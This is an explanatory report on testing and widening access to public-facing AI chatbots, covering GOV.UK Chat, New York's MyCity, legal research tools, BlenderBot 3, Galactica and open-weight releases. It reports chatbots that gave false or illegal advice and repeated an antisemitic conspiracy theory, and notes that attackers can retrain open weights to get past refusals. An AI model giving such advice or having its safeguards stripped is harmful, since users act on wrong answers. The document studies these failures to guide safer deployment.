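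General-purpose models almost never decline such questions. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of these models for the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, and its partners. Their dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question-and-answer pairs. A language model wrote these from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, in the style of people asking for help on Reddit and other forums.

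The researchers had a small Llama model split each reply into separate claims and compare them with the facts in the reference answer. If a reply makes $\hat{K}$ claims, the reference answer has $K$ facts, and the reference supports $S$ of the claims, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{\hat{K}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right)$$

and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. A reply that makes ten claims, four of which match a reference answer with five facts, has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.8 and a score of 0.53. The table shows some of the results when the models saw no example answers first.

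| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined | Extra claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The typical answer was good, but a minority scored very badly, which pulled the means below the medians. A user cannot easily tell which kind she has received. Among the examples the Open Data Institute gives, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could lead the parent to spend money needlessly. Qwen3 32B wrongly answered that a pregnant woman could get a particular maternity grant in Scotland.

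Each model declined at most 1.4% of questions, whereas GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. The true rate may be zero for most of the models, because the software that detected refusals also mislabelled about one valid answer in 150 as a refusal. Every question in the benchmark has an answer on GOV.UK, so a perfectly informed model would have had no reason to decline, but these models answered almost every question without being perfectly informed.

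The scores are not comparable with GDS's 90%, because the benchmark gives credit for each correct claim, while GDS marks the whole answer. A score of 0.87 therefore does not mean that 87% of answers were right. If an answer makes ten claims and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole answer is right only $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, of the time.

The benchmark's scores may also be too high. Since recall can't exceed 1, a score of 0.92 requires the judge to accept at least 86% of a reply's claims. Claude's replies made nearly 17 more claims on average than the reference answers, so the judge must have accepted many extra claims with only about 500 characters of reference text to check them against. Some of those claims were repetition, and Majithia and colleagues found that the judge agreed well with people on a sample of outputs. But an 8-billion-parameter judge may still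 have accepted claims that an expert would have questioned.

The models also had to answer without searching the web, so the results probably understate the accuracy of chatbots that look up current rules. GDS says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. This is plausible, but GDS made the comparison itself and didn't name the assistants or give their scores in its post.

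### Narrow systems that still got it wrong

The chatbot that New York City released in autumn 2023 covered a narrower subject than GOV.UK Chat. It was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services, and was meant to help business owners check the city's rules, according to Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot that was caught telling businesses* (2026). StateScoop reported that it ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and that building its foundations cost nearly $600,000. The city's laws provided an agreed source for checking its answers, and the city employed people who knew those laws.

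Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in 2024 and found that business owners who followed its answers would break the law. It answered that shops could refuse cash, a practice the city had banned in 2020. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC’s troubled chatbot* reports that the chatbot also advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 housing subsidies.

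Wilkins, in *Fight City Hall*, quotes another answer in which the chatbot presented information about tips and then wrongly concluded that an employer could take a share of them. The model seems to have misinterpreted the information, so better retrieval might not have prevented the error. A second check that compared the conclusion with the text might have prevented it, as might an employment lawyer who read the answer before launch.

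The city kept the chatbot online. The following week, THE CITY (2024) found that it was still encouraging illegal behaviour, though its page now described it as "a beta product" and told users to double-check its answers. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to* (2026) reports that the city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would accept. Visitors also had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, said that cutting it could save money, and by 4 February the city had taken it down.

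MyCity's limited scope made its errors easy to find, but it was journalists who found them. Café owners deal with tips and cash every day, so a city lawyer who spent an afternoon checking the chatbot's answers to 50 ordinary questions would probably have exposed the problem. The warning was a poor substitute for that kind of test, because an owner who has to check every answer against the law gets little from the chatbot except a link to the right page.

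Lawyers have had similar trouble with expensive commercial products. In the Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 questions to legal research tools that retrieve cases and statutes before answering. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated 17% of the time, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research did so 33% of the time. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated 43% of the time, so retrieval helped, but the tools were much less reliable than some of their marketing had promised.

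Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had a 17% error rate across all questions. But Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI did so for only about a fifth and left most of the rest incomplete or unanswered. Excluding incomplete or missing answers, Lexis+ AI was wrong about a fifth of the time and Ask Practical Law AI nearly half the time. An error rate across all questions can therefore make a mostly unhelpful tool look careful.

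Both companies objected to the study. Thomson Reuters complained that the first version had tested Practical Law instead of Westlaw, its main research product. After the researchers got access to Westlaw and found the higher rate, Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests reflected how customers use the product and showed accuracy of about 90%. LexisNexis responded that it had promised genuine linked citations, not perfect answers.

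Thomson Reuters's criticism of the questions is reasonable. Many were deliberately difficult, and some rested on a false premise, such as one asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she had joined the majority. The rates therefore don't predict how often a lawyer would meet an error in ordinary work. The tests also date from 2024, and both companies have since changed their products. But a lawyer can't check a vendor's 90% figure without seeing the questions and marks behind it.

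A pilot can also understate how often a narrow system makes errors. The Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise asylum cases. In October 2026, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that spot checks on the summaries had found higher error rates than the pilot. Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. By contrast, Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported that GOV.UK Chat performed as well after it opened to all users of the government's app as it had in the pilot.

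### Whether open chatbots have caught up

Most leading chatbots can now search the web, which gives them some of the benefits of retrieval. They still make many mistakes, though the error rate varies greatly from test to test.

| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Broadcasting Union, October 2025 | News, in 14 languages | Four assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time |
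| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | Eleven chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Politics, health, foreign affairs and other news | About 30% of answers had at least one factual error |
| Which? | Personal finance in Britain | Accuracy from 58% (ChatGPT and Perplexity) to 67% (Gemini) |

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded the answers in EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The 45% figure in DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) measures misrepresentation of news content, not the rate of false statements. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested chatbots only on claims already known to be false, so it measures how they handle misinformation but doesn't show how often they err on ordinary questions.

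Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* comes closest to measuring a general error rate. It found verifiable mistakes, such as wrong dates, numbers and policy details, in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of all answers about elections contained an error.

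ChatGPT's 9% and GOV.UK Chat's 10% aren't directly comparable, because GDS also counts missing details as failures and Forum AI's questions were about the news. GOV.UK Chat runs on Claude models, which had errors in two out of five answers to open news questions but in about one in ten within GDS's system. The versions, questions and markers differed, so this only suggests that the source and the checks matter as well as the model.

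An agreed source should prevent the kind of mistakes that Which? found. ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to a service that no longer exists, and two of the tools gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Some mistakes began in the user's question. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for Isas, which are tax-free savings accounts. ChatGPT offered advice without pointing out that the allowance is £20,000.

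More recent results are better but still uneven. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the main false claims about the most sensitive subjects. But some chatbots gave outdated facts as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The second error would be serious for a tenant, because housing law differs between Scotland and England. The association's handbook covers only its own homes, so its assistant has less opportunity to make this mistake.

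Open chatbots have probably closed some of the gap in accuracy and may close more, because each better model improves both kinds of system. To measure the gap for its own tenants, the association could give 300 logged questions to the assistant and to an open chatbot with search, and have officers mark the replies without knowing which system wrote them. Suppose both systems get the same 6 questions wrong, the assistant alone gets another 9 wrong, and the chatbot alone gets another 27 wrong. The error rates are then 5% for the assistant and 11% for the chatbot. The six-point gap has a standard error of about two points, so it is unlikely to be chance.

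If next year's chatbot matched the assistant's 5% error rate, the association's best reason to keep paying for the assistant would be that officers can correct its 15 wrong answers. They can trace each one to a missing handbook page, a failed search or a misread passage, fix it, and add the question to their tests. If the chatbot made the same 15 errors, they could only report them to its provider and wait. The association has few enough pages to fix errors one at a time. GDS can also change its system, but it covers too many pages to write a fix for each question, so it has to find improvements that work across all of them.

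## Widening access to the general public

Once the assistant answers tenants reliably, the association will probably want it to do more. The association might open it to leaseholders, who have bought flats in its buildings and pay a yearly service charge instead of rent, or add parking permits to the allowed subjects. Either change brings questions the association hasn't tested, so its old results no longer cover everything the assistant does.

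### One group or one subject at a time

The association should make one change and look at the results before it makes another. If it invites leaseholders and adds parking in the same week, and complaints double, staff won't know which change to reverse.

Suppose it starts with leaseholders (the association's figures are still invented). For a few weeks, officers go on answering leaseholders' web messages while the assistant drafts replies that only staff see. Staff collect 400 messages this way and sort them by type. They find 24 types that appear once in the sample and never in the tenants' log, so the chance that the next leaseholder asks something new is about

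$$\frac{24}{400} = 6\%$$

For tenants the figure was 1.5%. If staff had added the 400 messages to the tenants' 2,000 and counted one-off types in the combined log, they would have found at most 54 in 2,400, or 2.25%, and missed most of the difference between the two groups. They should calculate the figure separately for each new group, then either write handbook pages for the new types or pass those questions to an officer.

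A familiar question can also need a new answer when a different kind of user asks it. A tenant and a leaseholder might both type "boiler off, who do I ring?", and staff would count the two messages as one type. The association repairs the tenant's boiler, but the leaseholder has to pay an engineer. The Good–Turing estimate can't detect this difference, so staff need to mark the reference answers that depend on who is asking, and the assistant will have to ask users who they are before giving those answers.

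Then staff rerun the three screens. For factual error, they grade the 400 drafts against the leases and service charge rules. They also rerun the tenants' old questions, because the search now covers the leaseholders' pages and could pick the wrong passage for a tenant. For toxicity, they write demeaning replies about service charge debts and check that the filter catches them. For bias, 400 messages are too few to detect a gap like the one in urgent repairs, so the association has to continue this screen after opening, with an officer checking every leaseholder's request that the assistant marks routine.

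### Deciding beforehand when to withdraw

Before opening the assistant to leaseholders, staff should also write down what would make them close it again. That decision will be harder later, when staff have announced the assistant, leaseholders have started to rely on it, and each bad week seems like an exception.

If the assistant makes a dangerous error even once, such as giving a leaseholder wrong advice about a gas leak, the association should switch off that subject within the hour and find the cause afterwards. For ordinary errors, it should act on the error rate. For example, officers could grade 100 randomly chosen replies to leaseholders each week and compare the share that are wrong with an expected rate of, say, 3%.

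| Trigger: wrong replies in 100 | Chance of a false alarm in a week, if 3% are wrong | Chance of catching it in a week, if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 18% | 98% |
| 8 or more | 1% | 79% |

If five wrong replies triggered withdrawal, the association would withdraw the assistant needlessly about once every six weeks, and staff would soon learn to ignore the rule. With a trigger of eight, this would happen about once in two years, but a serious decline could go undetected for a week or two. The association could use both thresholds, having officers grade another 100 replies after five wrong ones and closing access after eight.

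If the association withdraws the assistant, it should go back one stage. It closes the assistant to leaseholders, whose messages go to officers as before, and nothing changes for tenants. This works only if officers still have time to answer those messages, so the association shouldn't cut the housing team in the week it opens the assistant.

### GOV.UK Chat from 2023 to 2026

The British government's chatbot took nearly three years to get from its first prototype, in July 2023, to a public announcement.

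| Stage | Who could use it | Subject | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 prototype | Staff, then a dozen users, then 1,000 invited users | GOV.UK content | Not published |
| Pilot from November 2024 | 10,136 users of the website | Business | 23,838 |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 users | GOV.UK guidance | 2,670 |
| Quiet launch, 26 March 2026 | Anyone with the GOV.UK app | GOV.UK guidance | More than 15,000 by mid-May |
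| Official launch, 14 May 2026 | Anyone with the GOV.UK app | GOV.UK guidance | Not published |

The 2023 work on GOV.UK Chat had five phases of about two weeks each, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) studied the results of each before deciding on the next. In the first three, only civil servants used the chatbot, and some of them tried to make it misbehave. In the fifth phase, GDS found that the answers weren't accurate enough, and it then spent most of a year improving the chatbot. According to GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the next version answered only business questions. People reached it through links on selected business pages and a waiting list.

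The app pilot covered more subjects, ran on a new type of screen and used Anthropic's models instead of OpenAI's. Because GDS made all these changes between the pilots, it is hard to say which of them improved the answers. GDS limited the risk by keeping the pilot small. DSIT's official record, *GOV.UK Chat*, set a maximum of 2,000 users and four weeks, after which GDS would remove access. A fixed end date is a good substitute for a trigger, because the chatbot closes and stays closed unless somebody decides to reopen it.

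For the quiet launch, the Government Digital Service (GDS) added the chatbot to the app without publicity. It wanted to see how people used the service in real conditions and whether the safety measures worked. The larger sample could also reveal rarer faults. If a fault occurs once in 5,000 questions, there is a 59% chance that it won't occur in 2,670 questions, but only a 5% chance that it won't occur in 15,000. Staff still have to notice a fault when it occurs, so GDS uses software that monitors live traffic and flags possible problems for them to review. GDS also keeps questions and answers for 12 months, so staff can look for earlier cases of a newly discovered fault.

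More than 7,800 people had used the chatbot by its official launch, according to Government Digital Service figures. The app had 563,000 registered users that week (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), so about 1.4% of them had tried it. People who find an unadvertised feature are probably more comfortable with technology than those who come to it after hearing about it on the news. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) listed the next improvement as helping people ask a first question, especially those with little experience of AI. Questions from these less experienced users may well be vaguer than the ones in the pilots.

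Outsiders also began testing the chatbot once they could download it. In the month of the official launch, after two pilots and seven weeks of quiet use, LITRG found its wrong answer about giving a house to a sister. A tax specialist with a list of awkward questions can find errors in an afternoon that thousands of ordinary users might not notice. This error isn't a reason to think the stages failed, since nobody expected 100% accuracy.

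The Government Digital Service (GDS) still called the chatbot experimental in August. It had planned to start testing ways to put the chatbot on the main website later in 2026, which would help people without smartphones. GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) also describes experiments with a chatbot that carries out simple transactions for users. That would be a bigger step than giving another million people access, because users can check a wrong answer against the linked page but may not discover a wrongly completed form until they are penalised. GDS would need new tests and much stricter triggers for such a chatbot.

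### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Meta opened two models to the public in 2022 with far less preparation of this kind. The first was BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that could search the web and discuss almost any topic. Adults in the United States could use it from 5 August.

Meta had tested its chatbot in several ways, which Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe in *BlenderBot 3*. Paid testers held 100 short conversations with it and marked 2.1% of its replies factually incorrect. The researchers ran standard tests for unsafe replies and bias. They also tried the chatbot on the live site with a small number of users, who flagged about 15 of its 9,197 replies (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. A separate safety classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and the chatbot changed the subject if either check found a problem.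 According to Inverse, users also had to tick a box promising not to provoke offensive statements, but this limit relied on them keeping their promise.

Over the first weekend, people posted conversations in which Meta's chatbot gave its opinions of the company's chief executive and repeated an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Popular Science's *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation* reports that when a user objected to the theory, the chatbot first replied with a question about Jewish intelligence and apologised only after the user challenged it again. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called such replies "painful" to see but defended public demos as necessary.

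Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 chatbot messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. The rate of flags was close to the rate predicted from the small trial, and if anything slightly lower. But 0.11% of 260,000 is 286 messages in a few days, and a handful of screenshots was enough to cause a scandal. If Meta had opened access to the same model more slowly, the first dozen inappropriate messages would have appeared while few people were watching, and Meta could have decided whether to continue.

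Meta's figures also understated the problem. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied conversations from the first three and a half months and paid raters to judge a sample of the replies.

| | Ordinary conversations | Hostile conversations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's replies | 71% | 29% | 100% |
| Inappropriate, according to users' flags | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
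| Inappropriate, according to paid raters | 0.59% | 2.4% | 1.1% |

The raters found about 11 times as many inappropriate replies as users had flagged. In hostile conversations they found 23 times as many, presumably because someone trying to get an offensive reply has little reason to complain about it. The raters also judged 46% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate to be good. The association should therefore treat complaints as leads to follow up, and estimate its error rate by having officers grade a random sample of replies.

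The table also helps explain how a model can get worse on opening day without changing. If a share $a$ of replies goes to hostile users, the overall rate is

$$(1-a) \times 0.59\% + a \times 2.4\%$$

If perhaps 5% of the invited users in a pilot are hostile, the rate would be 0.68%. At the 29% Meta got, it is 1.1%. Xu and colleagues sorted the conversations with an automatic classifier and a cut-off they admit was fairly arbitrary, so the exact figures matter less than the direction. A deployer who moves from invited users to the public should expect more hostility.

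The second model Meta opened to the public fared worse than the first. In November 2022, Meta offered a public demo of Galactica, a model for scientists, and withdrew it within days. Meta had trained Galactica on a curated collection of scientific knowledge and compared it with other models on academic benchmarks. According to *Galactica* (2022), the largest version scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM. It scored 68.2% on a test of writing equations, against 49.0% for GPT-3.

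These were good results for the time, but a score of 20.4% means that the model got about four out of five problems wrong. The benchmarks also had fixed answers, whereas visitors to the demo could ask for whole encyclopedia articles. The model would write one on the history of bears in space just as it would on the speed of light. Such an article can contain dozens of claims and references, and false ones can be hard to spot because they look much like the rest. Meta had restricted the subjects in the training text, but that did not stop people from asking about others. A more limited demo might have offered only the equation task, for which Meta had a test score.

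### What an open product can still do

A provider that lets anyone ask anything gives up the scope statement, the complete set of reference answers and the fallback reply. It still has five main ways to reduce faults.

A developer can train the model to behave better on every subject at once. OpenAI further trained GPT-3 to follow users' intentions, and customers overwhelmingly preferred the new InstructGPT models, which were also less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text. Mistakes in training are slow to correct, however. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it hadn't filtered toxic text from GPT-3's training data as aggressively as it might have, because it first saw the model as a tool for internal research. By the time it had paying customers, it could improve the filtering only for later models.

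General classifiers can check inputs and outputs on any subject for hate, threats and similar faults, but they also flag some work by novelists and translators by mistake. *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, recommended usage policies that ban uses such as spam, fraud and the classification of people by protected characteristics. OpenAI found that it responded more slowly to misuse that its policies did not clearly cover.

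Monitoring accounts works better than judging each message on its own, because people who abuse a chatbot tend to do it repeatedly. Shuster and colleagues describe an experiment on learning safely from users' feedback. The trained system had an error rate of 4% when all the users were helpful and 31% when half were trolls. Removing suspicious messages one by one lowered the rate to 19%, and also considering each user's other messages lowered it to 12%. The provider of the open twin could use this method to warn or suspend people who keep seeking abusive replies, but it would need accounts or another way to recognise returning users.

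That leaves fast correction. The number of people a fault reaches is roughly the number of replies per day, times the fault's frequency, times the days until someone fixes it. If the twin sends a billion replies a day, a fault that occurs once in a million replies reaches 1,000 people a day, and fixing it three days sooner spares 3,000 people. At the association's 500 replies a day, the same fault would occur about once every five and a half years. An open provider therefore has much more reason to spend money on engineers who can change a prompt or a filter at night.

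Most of these safeguards help more with abuse than with honest mistakes. A provider can suspend someone who collects racist jokes, but when a parent gets a wrong answer about a birth certificate, there is no abusive account to suspend or banned word to filter. Better training, web search and quick correction can reduce such errors, but someone still has to recognize them, and the parent usually doesn't know the answer is wrong.

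### Checks that stay behind when the weights leave

When a provider publishes a model's weights, it passes on the effects of training but not the software around the model. BlenderBot 3, for example, relies mainly on a classifier outside the model for safety. The previous version had learned during training to avoid unsafe replies, but Shuster and colleagues chose the classifier because their tests had found it safer without making the chatbot duller.

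That was a sensible choice for Meta's own website. But Meta also let anyone download the 3-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions. When the researchers tested the 3-billion-parameter model without its outside checks, at least one of three automatic tools flagged 5% of its replies to safe messages and 29% to one set of unsafe messages. On the live site, with the checks running, users flagged 0.04% of the same model's replies. The figures aren't comparable, since users flag far less than they should and the test messages were unusually bad. Still, anyone who put the downloaded model straight on a website would have been running it without those checks, so the live site's safety record would not have applied.

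Newer open-weight models have had much more safety training, so they keep more of their protections, though not all, when run outside the provider's servers. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it warned in their model card that determined attackers could train them further to get past refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. It also told developers that they might need to add safeguards to match the ones built into its own products. The 99.6% that gpt-oss-120b scored on an older test for hate and abuse therefore applies to the model as OpenAI released it, and is little evidence of how an altered copy would behave.

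A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to withdraw it. Microsoft could cap Bing's conversations within days, and xAI could remove the code behind Grok's antisemitic posts, because both companies ran their own systems. A developer of open weights can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but the old files still work. It can set usage policies only as licence terms.

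The association can manage this problem. If it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would keep its topic classifier, its filter and its officers, and could close the service at any time. It would have to check for safer versions itself. The developer can't know whether other people who download the model will be as careful. Researchers disagree about how responsible the developer is for what those people do. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of those working on language technology thought that professionals were responsible for later misuse of what they publish.

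### The case for opening up

Many people think widening access slowly and cautiously is a mistake, and one good argument for their view is that developers are poor at predicting what will go wrong. OpenAI prepared for political disinformation and then stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. It also found that academic tests often didn't reflect the problems it saw in practice, because their prompts differed in style from real ones or they measured only one kind of bias. OpenAI used what it learned to build new tests and classifiers, which it then used to clean the training data for later models. It believed that research alone would have taught it far less.

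OpenAI's experience is strong evidence that developers learn things from real use that they can't learn from closed testing. On the whole, it supports widening access gradually more than opening to everyone at once. OpenAI learned these lessons while it was still reviewing applications and piloting new uses with a few customers, and it ended the waiting list after it had become more confident about detecting misuse.

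BlenderBot 3 is a better example in favor of public release. Paid testers would probably not have supplied 60,000 hostile conversations, and Meta's researchers used the public's conversations to train an improved version. Raters judged 94.4% of the improved version's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original, and it gave safer replies in difficult conversations. Meta also released the conversations, with identifying details removed, so that other researchers could use them. However, most of the benefit went to later users rather than to the people exposed to the offensive replies in August 2022. Meta could also have collected hostile conversations from a capped number of volunteers, though perhaps not as many or as inventive.

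Solaiman warns that if only a few rich companies can build and study these systems, those companies decide how the models behave and what the public hears about them. Most of these companies are in Western countries, but people all over the world use their products. People from the groups most affected rarely work there, and a model developed with fewer perspectives is more likely to work badly for some groups. Even a content filter involves value judgements, since what sexual content is acceptable, for instance, depends on religion, culture and local law. Outside researchers can learn only so much by typing questions into a hosted model, but with the weights they can examine how it works and test a fix.

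Few people can afford the $200,000 of graphics chips needed to run the largest models, so releasing their weights doesn't spread power very evenly. But a university or a small company can run a smaller model, and it is better for hundreds of organisations to be able to inspect a model than for one. Meta tried a compromise with the largest version of BlenderBot 3, which it offered on request to academics, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. This gives researchers access but leaves Meta to decide who counts as a researcher, which is part of what Solaiman objects to.

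None of these arguments is a strong objection to the tenants' assistant, because restricting a product's scope doesn't have to restrict who can examine it. Anyone can ask the assistant about rent, including a journalist or a tenants' union, just as anyone with the app could test GOV.UK Chat on capital gains tax. The association could also publish its scope statement, test questions and error rates. The arguments apply much more to the company that supplies the underlying model. If it keeps the weights private and admits few outside researchers, the association's tenants depend on decisions about bias and toxicity that neither they nor their landlord can inspect.
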